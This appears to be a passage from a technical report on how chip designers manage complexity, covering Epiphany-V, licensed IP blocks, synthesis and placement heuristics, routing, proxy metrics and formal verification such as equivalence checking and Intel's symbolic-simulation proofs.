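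The number of lines of code is only a rough measure of the number of decisions. Some lines only declare a name, while one that sets the width of a connection may reflect weeks of argument. The code also leaves out abandoned designs, and Olofsson tried many layouts for the core before settling on one. But even if every line recorded ten decisions, the transistor count would still be about 7,500 times the number of decisions. Olofsson wrote the paper before the first chips came back from the factory, so it shows how little distinct design a layout of this size needed, but not whether the chip worked.

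### What copying does not remove

Connecting a thousand copies of a good core can create problems in the processor as a whole. In Epiphany-V, if a core writes a value to another core's memory and then reads it back, it may receive the old value. Writes and read requests travel on separate networks, so the read can arrive first. Examining one core alone would not reveal this problem, and programmers have to allow for it.

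The size of the array also caused physical problems. Olofsson says it needed new circuits to distribute the clock and power, synchronise the cores and tolerate faults. Routing the core was much harder at 16 nm than on his earlier 28 and 65 nm chips. The factory restricted the direction of certain lines, a manufacturing detail that abstraction should have hidden, and this restriction and the shape of the memory macros helped make the whole chip about twice as long as it is wide.

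Adding copies of a core makes a chip more complex because the copies may need to interact. Epiphany-V has 1,024 cores, so more than 500,000 pairs might need to communicate. It connects them in a regular mesh, in which each core's router links only to its neighbours. Each router compares a message's destination with its own position and passes the message on, so that it travels along one direction of the mesh and then the other. Designers can therefore repeat one small router design instead of building half a million separate connections. However, messages may need the same links at the same time, and engineers have to study that in the whole array.

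### Blocks from other companies

Copies can also come from outside the project. Some companies, including ones Ernst interviewed, license ready-made blocks but never make or sell chips themselves. Engineers call these blocks *IP* (for intellectual property). A licence may cover RTL, which the buyer synthesizes along with its own code, or a finished layout, which the buyer places as a macro. Arm, for example, licenses the processor designs in most mobile phones.

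The buyer of a memory controller or a processor core needs to understand its connections, timing and documented behaviour, but not every line inside it. Such a block is a hidden module in Baldwin and Clark's sense, sold by another company. Licensing it doesn't reduce the number of decisions that went into the chip, but the buyer's team makes fewer of them because engineers at the other company already made the rest. The buyer also inherits any errors in the block and still has to make it work with the others. On Epiphany-V, integrating blocks of this kind took one month of a schedule that adds up to ten.

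### How complex are chips, then?

The argument's first premise was that chips are extremely complex designs. A single project's transistor count is poor evidence for this. Epiphany-V has billions of transistors but 61,000 lines of RTL, about the length of a moderately large computer program. Leading processors have far more distinct content, but they also contain a lot of memory and many copies of the same blocks, and their makers seldom publish how much RTL they wrote.

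Much more complexity lies below the RTL, in the manufacturing process, cells, memory macros and EDA software, and inside licensed blocks. Counting all of that makes the premise much stronger. But thousands of people built it over decades, and no design team ever had to handle it all at once. Anyone who cites this larger total as a precedent for ending the acute risk period has to explain how a new field could acquire its own equivalent in the short time Yudkowsky allows.

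Chip designers also deliberately kept their designs manageable. They accepted larger chips to keep the design rules simple, slower chips to leave safe margins, and less freedom of layout to build from regular tiles. The premise is therefore true in the narrower sense that people have directed very large designs after dividing them into parts that interact weakly. The third premise concerns whether designs in other fields can be divided this way.

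## How do the tools find good circuits and layouts?

Dividing a chip into blocks gives each design program a smaller problem, but even a tiny block leaves an enormous number of choices. The accumulator that Wang and Oruklu laid out has 30 cells. If there were exactly 30 positions, there would be about 2.65 × 10³² ways to arrange the cells. A computer checking a billion arrangements per second would need about eight million billion years to try them all.

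*Modeling of a hardware VLSI placement system* (2005), a thesis from the Rochester Institute of Technology, notes that finding the best placement is NP-complete. This large family of problems also includes finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. For each of them, the work needed by every known method that always finds the best answer grows explosively with the size of the problem in the worst case. Better mathematics probably won't change this. Design programs therefore use *heuristics*, methods that usually find a good answer but don't guarantee the best one.

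### Choosing the gates

A synthesis program turns RTL into a graph of AND gates and inverters. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and an inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Together they can express any logical rule. For example, "b or c" means the same as "not (not-b and not-c)", so an OR takes one AND gate and some inverters. According to *Inverter Redistribution through Self-Dual and Self-Anti-Dual Function Transformation* (2026), such graphs are among the most widely used representations in logic synthesis. They record an inverter as a mark on a connection, so the only nodes are AND gates, and the program counts only those.

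Many different graphs can describe the same circuit. Suppose an output must be 1 when a and b are both 1, or when a and c are both 1. A direct translation needs three AND nodes: one for a and b, one for a and c, and one to combine them. The same rule can be written as "a and (b or c)", which needs only two.

The program finds such savings by *rewriting*. It takes a small piece of the graph, works out its output for every combination of inputs, and looks for a smaller piece with the same outputs. A piece with four inputs has only 16 combinations, so this is quick. *Refactoring* does something similar with larger pieces, and *resubstitution* rebuilds a node from others already in the graph. *Balancing* shortens chains. If a circuit combines a with b, then combines the result with c, and then with d, the signal from a passes through three nodes. Combining a with b and c with d first reduces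 this to two.

The widely used program ABC applies these operations repeatedly. Each one changes only part of the graph, so the program can get stuck on a graph that no single operation improves, even though a better one exists. *E-Syn* (2024) tries to avoid this by storing many equivalent forms of the circuit and choosing among them later, using estimates that better match real cells.

The next step, *technology mapping*, covers the graph with cells from the library. *CellE* (2026) states the condition: the netlist must compute the same function as the graph and contain only library cells. Suppose an inverter costs 2 units of area, a two-input NAND 3, and an AND or an OR 4. The library also has a cell that computes "not (a and (b or c))" for 4. The example circuit could then cost 9, 8 or 6 units:

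| Starting graph | Cells | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three nodes | Three NANDs | 9 |
| Two nodes, one cell for each | An OR and an AND | 8 |
| Two nodes, one cell over both | The combined cell and an inverter | 6 |

To find the cover with the smallest total area, the program lists several *cuts* for each node. A cut is a small group of signals that together determine the node's value. For each cut, the program looks for a cell that can compute the node from those signals, and adds the cell's area to the smallest area already found for each signal. It works from the inputs to the outputs, then goes back from the outputs and keeps only the cells it needs. If every node feeds only one other node, this gives the smallest-area cover. When several parts of the circuit share a node, the program may count its area more than once, and finding the smallest-area cover becomes hard again.

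The number of AND nodes is only a rough guide to area. "Not (a and b and c)" takes two nodes, like the example above, but a single three-input NAND cell covers it. If that cell has an area of 4, the circuit is smaller than the example's, which has an area of 6. When the program simplifies the graph, it reduces a *proxy cost*, a quickly computed score that a tool optimises in place of the true measure, which is slow to compute. Layout programs rely on proxies even more.

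### Measuring a layout by its wires

The usual proxy for a placement is *half-perimeter wirelength* (HPWL). A net is a group of pins that the chip's wires must join. For each net, the program takes the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins and adds its width to its height:

```
HPWL = sum over all nets of
       (largest x - smallest x) + (largest y - smallest y)
```

Suppose a net has four pins, at (1,1), (4,2), (2,5) and (6,3), measured in micrometres. The x values run from 1 to 6 and the y values from 1 to 5, so the half-perimeter estimate is 5 + 4 = 9 micrometres. The shortest wiring that joins these pins with only horizontal and vertical segments is 10 micrometres long. The estimate matches the shortest wiring for nets of two or three pins but can be too low for larger ones. It also ignores detours around crowded areas. Its great advantage is speed, because when a cell moves,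 the program has to recalculate only the nets attached to that cell.

### Simulated annealing

The simplest way to improve a placement is to try small changes and keep those that shorten the wires, but this can get stuck. Suppose four cells, A, B, C and D, sit in a row, and the program may only swap neighbours. Ten wires join A to B, and ten join C to D. C and D also have one wire each to a contact one step to the left of the first cell.

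In the order A B C D, the pairs use 20 units of wire, and the wires to the contact use 3 and 4, for a total of 27. The order C D A B uses only 23. To get there, the program first has to swap B and C, which separates both pairs and raises the total to 46. The other two swaps leave the total at 27. A program that accepts only improvements therefore never reaches 23.

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, found a way out by borrowing a rule from the simulation of atoms. The program accepts every change that doesn't raise the cost, and accepts a worse one with this probability:

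```
probability = exp(-increase / temperature)
```

The temperature here is a number that the program controls. Swapping B and C increases the cost by 19. At a temperature of 10, the program accepts the swap with probability exp(−1.9), or about 15%. At a temperature of 5 the probability is about 2%, and at 1 it is about six in a billion. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and makes the swap if the number is below the probability.

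Simulated annealing starts at a temperature high enough to accept almost any change, then lowers it slowly until the layout stops changing. Metalworkers also cool metal slowly when they anneal it, so that the atoms settle into an orderly crystal; fast cooling leaves defects. The broad arrangement of a layout settles at high temperatures and the details settle later. In a test on finding the shortest tour of up to 6,000 cities, Kirkpatrick and colleagues got an average step of at most 0.95, against about 1.12 for a method that always goes to the nearest unvisited city.

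People have to supply four things: a way to describe an arrangement, a set of allowed changes, a score to minimize and a cooling schedule. These choices strongly affect the search. If the program in the example could swap whole pairs of cells, it would go from 27 to 23 in one move and never need to accept a worse layout.

### Cells as electric charges

Annealing changes a few cells at a time, which is slow when a block has millions of them. *Analytical* placers move all the cells at once. They treat each position as a number that can vary continuously and reduce this cost:

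```
cost = wirelength + λ × density penalty
```

(This λ is a weight, unrelated to the λ in Conway's design rules.) Minimizing wirelength alone would pull the cells into a heap, so the density penalty pushes them apart. In the ePlace method, each cell carries a positive charge proportional to its area. *FFTPL* (2013), an early account of the idea, explains that the program subtracts the average charge, which makes underfilled regions negative. Cells in crowded regions then move towards emptier ones until the density evens out.

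In each round, the program takes these steps:

1. It lays a grid over the chip and adds up the cell area in each square to get the charge density, ρ.
2. It solves Poisson's equation, ∇²φ = −ρ, for the electric potential φ, which is high over crowded regions and low over empty ones.
3. It uses the slope of φ to find how hard, and in which direction, the density pushes each cell.
4. It adds the pull of the wires and moves every cell a short way in the combined direction.

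The program also raises λ as the rounds go on. Suppose a wire pulls a cell inward with a force of 1 and the density pushes it outward with a force of 0.2λ. The cell moves inward at λ = 1, the forces balance at λ = 5, and the cell moves outward at λ = 10. The early rounds therefore bring connected cells together, and the later ones spread them out.

HPWL needs a small change before this works. Only a net's outermost pins affect it, so it gives the program no direction in which to move the others. *Bridging the Initialization Gap* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which replaces the largest and smallest coordinates with weighted averages dominated by the outermost pins. If each pin is weighted by e^x to estimate the largest x and by e^−x to estimate the smallest, the net above gets 5.67 instead of 6 and 1.39 instead of 1. The result is slightly wrong, but it changes smoothly as any pin moves.

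The method is practical because Poisson's equation can be solved quickly, with work that grows only a little faster than the number of grid squares. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports a speedup of more than 30 times from DREAMPlace, a placer that runs on GPUs. The spread-out cells still overlap slightly and don't line up in rows, so a separate step moves them to legal positions and another makes small local improvements.

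### Rerouting in rounds

A router also works on a grid, where each part has room for a limited number of wires. If it gives every net its shortest path, many nets end up in the same places. If it treats each finished wire as an obstacle, the result depends on the order in which it routes the nets, and the last ones may have no path left.

In the 1990s, McMurchie and Ebeling, in *PathFinder*, developed a router that lets signals share space at first and then makes the shared space more expensive. They built it for FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips, and derived it from an earlier method for custom chips. The cost of using a piece of wiring is

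```
cost = (b + h) × p
```

where b is a basic cost, such as the delay. The router increases h after every round in which too many signals use that piece, and never lowers it. The factor p depends on how many other signals are using the piece at that moment. The router raises the p penalty gradually, because a sudden jump could force signals onto long routes and crowd other areas.

Suppose three signals have to get through passages A, B and C, and each passage has room for one. Signal 1 can take B at a cost of 10 or A at 11. Signal 2 can take C at 10 or B at 13. Signal 3 can only take C. To keep the example simple, let p stay at 1, and let h rise by 2 each time signals share a passage:

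| Round | h on B | h on C | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Shared passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | B | C | C | C |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | B | C | C | C |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | B | B | C | B |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | A | C | C | C |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | A | B | C | None |

Signal 1 started with a passage to itself, but it had to move for all three signals to fit. No part of the program identified this in advance. The rising costs pushed signal 2 into B, which pushed signal 1 into A.

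The router can also consider which signals have little time to spare. McMurchie and Ebeling multiply the delay of a piece of wiring by a weight A, multiply its crowding penalty by 1 − A, and add the two. A is 1 for a connection on the slowest path of the circuit and close to 0 for one with plenty of time. If a piece has a delay of 1 and a crowding penalty of 6, the total is 1.5 for a connection with A = 0.9 and 5.5 for one with A = 0.1. The higher total makes the less urgent connection more likely to take a detour. On one type of FPGA, the slowest path was on average only 4.5% slower than the best the placement allowed.

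FPGA routers still largely work this way, according to *DiffRouter* (2026). *A Global Routing Method for Electronic Circuit Design Integrating Flow Matching* (2026) describes the same loop in the first, rough pass of chip routing. The program removes the nets that cause overcrowding, raises the penalty for using the crowded edges and tries again. On complex designs it may not finish within a reasonable number of rounds, and an engineer may then have to change the placement or the floorplan.

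### How far from the best?

Nobody knows the best placement of a large real circuit, so nobody can directly measure how far a tool falls short of it. In *Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality* (2007), Cong, Romesis and colleagues started with a layout and made up nets to suit it. In the simplest version, every net joins neighbouring cells packed so tightly that no arrangement could make its half-perimeter smaller. Seven pins on a square grid, for instance, need a half-perimeter of at least 4 units. Since every net's half-perimeter is as small as possible, the total is too. The researchers then gave placers the nets without the layout.

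In early tests of this kind, many leading tools used 60% to 150% more wire than necessary, or more. Better placers later cut the excess to 12% to 40%. Cong and colleagues then made more realistic circuits, with macros and empty space, whose known layouts were within 8% of the best possible. They ran nine academic placers on eight of these circuits. The best, APlace, used 20% more wire than the known layout on average, and the worst, Dragon, used 251% more. But on another set of circuits, in which more than half the nets were long, three placers came within 7% of the optimum every time.

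These placers date from 2007 or earlier, so the numbers don't measure current tools. The tests with only short nets exaggerate the errors placers make with such nets. The type of error is still informative, because large groups of cells sat slightly out of place together, and a program that adjusts a few neighbouring cells at a time cannot correct that.

Chips can work despite these shortfalls because many different layouts are good enough. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued that when engineers divide circuits between two chips, many divisions are nearly as good as the best one, so it isn't worth searching for the best. A similar point applies to placement, which their argument didn't cover, because a layout only has to meet limits. Grad and Stine's accumulator had so much slack that it would have worked just as well with longer wires. Longer wires still use more power, which is why companies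 pay for better tools.

### When a better score gives a worse chip

A placer that minimized total wire length perfectly could still produce a disappointing chip, because total wire length is only a proxy for how well the chip works. Suppose two wires must each deliver a signal within 20 units of time, and a wire's delay is its length squared. If both wires have length 4, their total length is 8 and each signal takes 16 units. If they have lengths 1 and 6, the total is only 7, but the longer wire takes 36 units and the circuit fails.

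Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, found this pattern in a processor called ariane133, which has about 169,000 cells and 132 macros. They gave it to several macro placers and put each result through the rest of the design process. Three of the layouts came out as follows, and lower is better in every column:

| Placer | HPWL (millions) | Routed wirelength (millions) | Worst timing miss | Sum of timing misses |
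|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDMP | 4.25 | 5.69 | 0.98 | 1,914 |
| OpenROAD | 5.26 | 6.83 | 0.50 | 597 |
| MaskPlace | 6.25 | 7.85 | 0.35 | 245 |

AutoDMP had the best proxy score and the shortest wires, but its worst path was late by about twice as much as OpenROAD's. MaskPlace had the longest wires and the best timing. AutoDMP's layout used about 2.5% less power and slightly less area than OpenROAD's. According to Wang and colleagues, a later step added fewer buffers to AutoDMP's layout, which saved power and area but left its slow paths slow.

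Chen and Han tested the proxy on ten circuits. They changed the settings of OpenROAD's macro placer to make 20 layouts of each, and ran all 200 through the complete process. A correlation of 1 would mean that HPWL ranked the layouts in the same order as their final timing. The average was −0.03, so HPWL was no use for predicting which layout would be fastest. Computing HPWL took less than 0.01 hours, compared with an average of 3.7 hours for the full process. A ranking made after the rough pass of routing took 0.20 hours and had a correlation of 0.86, so most of the information HPWL lacked was about where the wires would go.

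Wirelength can still be a useful measure. All 200 layouts came from one competent program, and HPWL could distinguish them from a random scatter of cells, which might be impossible to route. *See it to Place it* (2026) defends wirelength as the standard objective because wires directly affect delay and power, and because the final measures depend on many steps after placement. The usefulness of the estimate also depends on which wires it counts. In tests of variants of one placement method, *EGGPlacer* (2026) found that the HPWL of the macros alone had a correlation of −0.47 with the routed wirelength, so layouts with better scores tended to have longer wires. When the estimate included the ordinary cells, the average correlation within each circuit was 0.52.

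Developers can also train a program to predict the final result. Chen and Han's predictor estimates timing from the positions of all the cells, and a placer can use it to decide where to move them. On five circuits that weren't in the training data, their method reduced the worst timing miss by an average of 22% and the sum of the misses by 51%, compared with OpenROAD's macro placer. The predictor is still a proxy, and its rankings agreed only moderately with the final ones. Google's learned floorplanner, discussed later in this report, was also trained on a proxy cost.

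### What makes these tools narrow

Each of these programs starts from a fixed input. A placer receives a netlist and an outline, and it cannot change what the block does. People also write the objective. OpenROAD's macro placer, for example, balances six goals, including area and wirelength, and engineers set the weight of each.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues described annealing as an example of "artificial intelligence" in which the computer found a solution "almost uninstructed". This fairly describes how the program chooses its moves, since nobody tells it where to put a cell. But people define what counts as a good layout, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues noted that deciding what to include in the cost function takes insight into the problem.

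The programs also have no model of the world outside the circuit. A placer works with areas, positions and connections. Running it a thousand times longer might improve its score on the proxy, but wouldn't give it information about the factory, the customer or the engineers. A layout that does well on the proxy but badly on the true measure is slow or crowded, and later checks such as timing analysis can detect this.

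Some newer tools are less clearly narrow, although Chen and Han's predictor still only estimates timing, power and area. *See it to Place it* uses a vision-language model, which handles images and text and has learned about much more than circuits. In this method, though, the model only suggests positions for macros, and a search program scores the resulting layouts. Synopsys and Cadence sell products that use reinforcement learning to choose settings for other design tools, a job engineers used to do themselves. Their customers still have to decide what counts as a good result.

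## How is a design checked when nobody can read all of it?

The programs that simplify netlists and move cells change a circuit many times between RTL and layout, and any change could introduce an error. Engineers can't find such errors by trying every input. A 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer testing a billion pairs per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Reading the netlist isn't practical either, because ten million gates at one per second would take nearly four months without a break, and the reader would have to start again whenever the engineers reran synthesis.

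Engineers therefore combine several checks, each with a definite but limited guarantee.

### Simulation

Simulation checks a design only on the inputs in the testbench. Suppose a 64-bit adder has a fault that loses a carry only when the carry travels all the way from the lowest bit to the highest. This happens when both numbers have a 1 in the lowest bit and they differ in each of the next 62 bits. Random inputs do this on average once in 2⁶⁴ tries, or about once in 585 years at a billion tries per second. An engineer who thinks of long carries can find the fault in one test, by adding 1 to 2⁶³ − 1.

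Test teams therefore steer their random inputs. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual practice at Intel. Engineers list every interesting situation they can think of, then run biased random tests until most of the situations have occurred, hoping the tests will also reach situations missing from the list. The share of the list that has occurred is one measure of *coverage*, and it becomes very hard to raise beyond some point well below 100%.

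Simulation is also slow. Intel's simulation of the whole Core i7 processor ran at 2 to 3 clock ticks per second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation a large server farm did before tape-out equaled no more than a few minutes of running one real processor.

Another measure of coverage is how much of the RTL the tests have exercised. A high figure can mislead, because a testbench may run a line of code without checking its result. *NotSoTiny* (2025) found that the testbenches of the hardware projects it examined had a median coverage of about 67% and a median of one assertion, a statement that must hold while the circuit runs. Code that language models wrote for these projects passed the testbenches 95% to 97% of the time when it compiled. One remedy is to put deliberate errors into the RTL and see whether the testbench catches them. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware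 Design Verification* (2026) stresses this step, because a testbench that accepts the correct design can still accept faulty ones.

### Proving that two circuits agree

In formal equivalence checking, a program can show that two circuits always give the same outputs, without trying every input. It joins them into one larger circuit, called a *miter*, in which both receive the same inputs and an XOR gate compares each pair of corresponding outputs. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, so the circuits are equivalent if no XOR gate can output 1.

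The two-gate and three-gate circuits from the discussion of synthesis make a very small example:

```verilog
f1   = (a & b) | (a & c);   // three gates
f2   = a & (b | c);         // two gates
diff = f1 ^ f2;             // 1 if they disagree
```

The symbols `&`, `|` and `^` stand for AND, OR and XOR. If `diff` were 1, exactly one of `f1` and `f2` would be 1. But if `f1` is 1, then `a` is 1 and so is at least one of `b` and `c`, which makes `f2` 1 too. If `f2` is 1, then `a` is 1 and so is at least one of `b` and `c`, so one of the two products in `f1` is 1, which makes `f1` 1 too. `diff` is therefore never 1.

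Now suppose a faulty program had used XOR instead of OR and produced `f3 = a & (b ^ c)`:

| a | b | c | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The faulty circuit gives the correct output for seven of the eight inputs. The equivalence checker would report the eighth, a = b = c = 1, and an engineer could simulate that input to see the error.

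The program that does this reasoning is usually a *SAT solver*, which looks for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each gate becomes a few conditions. For `x = a & b` they are "x is 0 or a is 1", "x is 0 or b is 1" and "x is 1 or a is 0 or b is 0". A final condition requires `diff` to be 1. Whenever the solver reaches a contradiction, it adds a condition that rules out the combination responsible, so it doesn't try that combination again. If it finds values that satisfy every condition, they include an input on which the circuits differ. If it proves that none exist, the circuits are equivalent, provided the program translated their gates into conditions correctly.

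Large miters need another method. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard one, *sweeping*. The program feeds random values to the miter and records which internal signals always match. It then tries to prove each match, starting near the inputs, and merges the two signals when it succeeds. This gradually shrinks the miter, provided the two circuits still have much in common inside.

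Circuits with storage need one more step. For the accumulator, the checker pairs each flip-flop in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist, and compares the next total for every current total and input. If both versions start with the same total, and the same total and input always lead to the same next total, they agree after every tick. This pairing fails when engineers add or move flip-flops, so they use a more general method called sequential equivalence checking. *NoTB* (2026), which relies on a commercial tool of this type, classifies results as equivalent, non-equivalent or inconclusive. An inconclusive result doesn't establish whether the two versions match.

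Seger (2015) reported in *Formal Hardware Verification* that Intel was running every design through equivalence checking before tape-out, and that any design engineer could use the tools.

### Proving a stated property

Equivalence checking needs a second circuit for comparison, and the first RTL of a new block has none. *Model checking* compares the RTL with statements that engineers write. For the accumulator, one could be:

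```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) reset |=> acc == 0);
```

This states that if reset is on at one tick, the total is 0 at the next. The program tries either to prove the statement for every possible sequence of inputs or to find a sequence that breaks it. An engineer who believed the misleading comment in Grad and Stine's file would have written `!reset` (reset is off). The program would then produce a counterexample, such as a total of 5 that becomes 6 while reset is 0. This would expose the contradiction that synthesis did not report, but a person would still have to decide whether the comment or the code was wrong.

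The simplest form of model checking copies the circuit once for each clock tick, links the copies and gives the chain to a solver. With 20 copies, the check covers only the first 20 ticks, so an error on the 21st can go undetected. Proving that a statement holds at every tick usually relies on induction, which means showing that it holds at the start and that if it holds at one tick, it holds at the next.

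Such a statement can be hard to find. Suppose a four-bit counter runs from 0 to 9 and returns to 0, and engineers want to prove that it never reaches 12. "The count is not 12" fails the induction because it allows 11, which leads to 12, even though the counter never reaches 11. "The count is at most 9" passes, and it rules out 12. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) mentions methods such as IC3 that can prove properties for any number of steps. These methods search automatically for stronger statements of this kind.

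### Timing, shapes and connections

The accumulator's slack came from static timing analysis, which involves no simulated inputs. Once the clock tree exists, the calculation also includes the time the clock signal takes to reach each flip-flop. Suppose the clock period is 900 ps, and the clock signal reaches the first flip-flop 40 ps and the second 30 ps after it leaves its source:

```
arrival  = 40 (clock) + 90 (flip-flop) + 510 (gates) + 180 (wires)
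         = 820 ps
required = 900 (period) + 30 (clock) - 50 (settling time)
         = 880 ps
slack    = 880 - 820 = 60 ps
```

If a low supply voltage made the flip-flop, gates and wires 10% slower, the signal would arrive at 898 ps and the slack would be −18 ps. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis for several combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation. The guarantee covers all inputs, but only under the conditions the engineers list and with the delays and constraints they supply. Some paths look slow although no input can send a signal along them. Engineers exempt these in the constraint file, but if they exempt a path that signals do use, the analysis misses any timing fault on it.

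A clean result from design-rule checking means no shape in the layout breaks a rule on the factory's list. The check does not test what the circuit does.

To compare the layout with the netlist, a program finds a transistor wherever a control-terminal strip crosses a conducting region of silicon, follows the metal to find the connections, and checks the resulting circuit against the intended one. If a router swapped two wires, every shape could still be legal, but this comparison would report the swap. The comparison depends on the cell library, which holds a logical rule and a transistor circuit for each cell. If a cell's rule and circuit disagree, the layout can match the netlist and still compute the wrong result.

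### Checking a step and checking the specification

| Check | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Expected outputs for the inputs tried | All other inputs |
| Model checking | A stated property, for all time or a set number of ticks | Properties nobody stated |
| Equivalence checking | The same function for every input | Errors in the original RTL |
| Static timing analysis | Every path on time under the listed conditions | Wrong constraints, unlisted conditions |
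| Design-rule checking | No shape that breaks a listed rule | Whether the circuit is the right one |
| Comparison of layout with netlist | The same components and connections | Errors in the netlist |

The last four are *step checks*, which test whether a translation or layout step preserved what came before it. Equivalence checking and the layout comparison test this directly. Timing analysis checks that every signal arrives before the next clock tick, and design-rule checking checks that the factory can make the wires as drawn. The RTL description assumes both. If the first netlist matches the RTL, the final netlist matches the first, and the layout matches the final netlist, then the layout does what the RTL describes. Step checks are largely automatic, and within their assumptions they cover nearly everything.

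Simulation and model checking of the RTL are mostly *specification checks*, which help people find out whether the design is what they wanted. Both depend on a list of tests or properties that someone had to think of. Model checking can prove each listed property completely, but it can't supply the missing ones. If nobody thought about the accumulator's overflow, no property covers it, and all the checks can pass. Seger's slides show a solid formal link from RTL to layout but have question marks earlier in the process, where ideas become a specification.

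### Why engineers accept netlists they have never read

Synthesis programs make mistakes. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) reports that its testing method found 18 valid bugs in FPGA synthesis and simulation tools within three months. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) lists several cases in which a widely used tool produced a circuit that did not match its source code.

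Engineers can still use such programs because a separate program checks the result. The equivalence checker compares the RTL with the netlist and doesn't need a record of how synthesis produced it. Synthesis can therefore try any heuristic, and if the netlist is wrong, engineers only have to rerun synthesis, as long as the checker rejects the netlist. When a solver reports an input on which two circuits differ, engineers can confirm the difference with one simulation.

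The check also has a precise standard, which is that the two circuits must give the same outputs for every input. Engineers can ignore the insides of a netlist because a program can test exactly what they need from it, which is that it matches RTL that people have written and reviewed. They have no comparable test for whether a processor suits its customers.

### Where the proofs run out

Multipliers are the best-known obstacle. A multiplier adds many shifted copies of one number, and two designs may add them in different orders, so few of their internal signals match and sweeping has little to merge. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove two 16-bit multipliers equivalent on their middle output bit in 12 hours. Another method did it in 4 minutes by working out, in effect, a complete table of values for each signal. The table doubles with every added input bit.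 It takes about half a gigabyte per signal for a 16-bit multiplier, which has 32 input bits, and would take over two billion gigabytes per signal for a 32-bit multiplier.

Chen and colleagues therefore built a program that chooses between the two methods for each pair of signals. It proved 23 more of their 50 industrial circuits than the leading open tool did. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Beame, 2017) showed that many properties of common multipliers have short proofs, although solvers' running time grew exponentially with the number of bits, so part of the difficulty is finding the proofs.

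Engineers can also check a circuit with algebra. With bits written as 0 and 1, the AND of x and y is xy and their XOR is x + y − 2xy. A circuit that adds two bits uses the AND as its carry and the XOR as its sum digit. The carry is worth two, so the output equals 2xy + (x + y − 2xy) = x + y, which is the correct sum. *Verified Implementation of an Efficient Term-Rewriting Algorithm for Multiplier Verification on ACL2* (2022) reports that algebraic tools can verify isolated 256-bit multipliers in a few hours, sometimes minutes. But *Arisca* (2026) says that heavily optimized multipliers are still among the hardest circuits to verify automatically, and that industry has made limited use of the algebraic tools. When no tool finishes, engineers have to split the problem into smaller proofs by hand.

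Checkers can also have bugs. A *completeness* bug makes a checker fail to prove a true statement, which wastes time. A *soundness* bug makes it accept a false one, which can send a faulty design to the factory. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a test program that found both types in major commercial equivalence checkers, including tools that engineers trusted for sign-off. The vendors have fixed the bugs. People disagree about how much danger such bugs pose in practice, and the paper itself includes doubts about it.

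When a solver reports that no input makes two circuits differ, it can also record a proof for a smaller program to check, which helps protect against errors in the solver. The main competition for SAT solvers has required such proofs since 2013. *Verifying the DPLL Algorithm in Dafny* (2019) attributes this requirement to randomized testing that had revealed bugs in many leading solvers, including soundness bugs. A checker helps less if the solver's developers also wrote it. *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) warned that this was typical and could mask bugs.

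### Intel's use of proof in place of testing

Intel relied mainly on proof to check the Core i7's execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out calculations (Kaivola et al., 2009). The cluster implements over 2,700 different microinstructions, the small operations into which a processor breaks its programs. A single microinstruction can combine two 80-bit numbers, which allows 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs.

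The engineers used *symbolic simulation*, which feeds variables such as a and b to the circuit instead of only 0s and 1s. Given a and b, an OR gate outputs the expression "a or b", which covers all four combinations of their values. Signals irrelevant to the operation get the value X, for unknown. An AND gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, since the unknown value can't affect the result. If the final outputs match the specification with these signals set to X, they match it for any values of those signals.

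The team kept simulation for the early stages and did a moderate amount of testing on hard cases, but dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster entirely. The work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people at any time, roughly the size of an ordinary test team. Much of it was writing formal specifications for the microinstructions. For the control logic, the team also had to find a statement that stays true at every tick, like "the count is at most 9" in the counter. This statement had about 800 parts. The proofs relied on assumptions about the rest of the chip, so the team automatically turned these into checks that ran during full-chip simulation, and corrected many assumptions as a result.

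Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the first chips, the lowest number for any cluster. Full-chip testing had caught two others that the proofs missed. Three of the five came from wrong specifications and two from proofs the team had not finished in time. In one case, the execution cluster correctly followed the protocol for working with the memory cluster, but the protocol gave the wrong result. These are Intel engineers' figures for their own project, and the other clusters may have been harder to get right. Symbolic simulation works best on self-contained calculations, and the team could reuse code from earlier projects.

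Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022) report in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* that comprehensive proof of execution engines was standard in virtually all Intel Core and Atom projects of the previous two decades. By then an engine had over 5,000 microinstructions, and the tools could prove most of them correct in one pass. Engineers still had to split complex operations such as high-precision multiplication into stages, and one such proof could take several calendar quarters. For 16-bit numbers, the team verified even multiplication followed by addition in a couple of weeks, without splitting it.

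The team found its first rare bug in less than a week. In another bug, the exact answer was about 0.02% smaller than the smallest number in the format's normal range. The circuit should have rounded it up to that number, but returned zero. The 32-bit version of the operation was still difficult to prove in 2025, when Phadke and Eranki described the problems Intel had with it in *Navigating Complexity to Convergence*.

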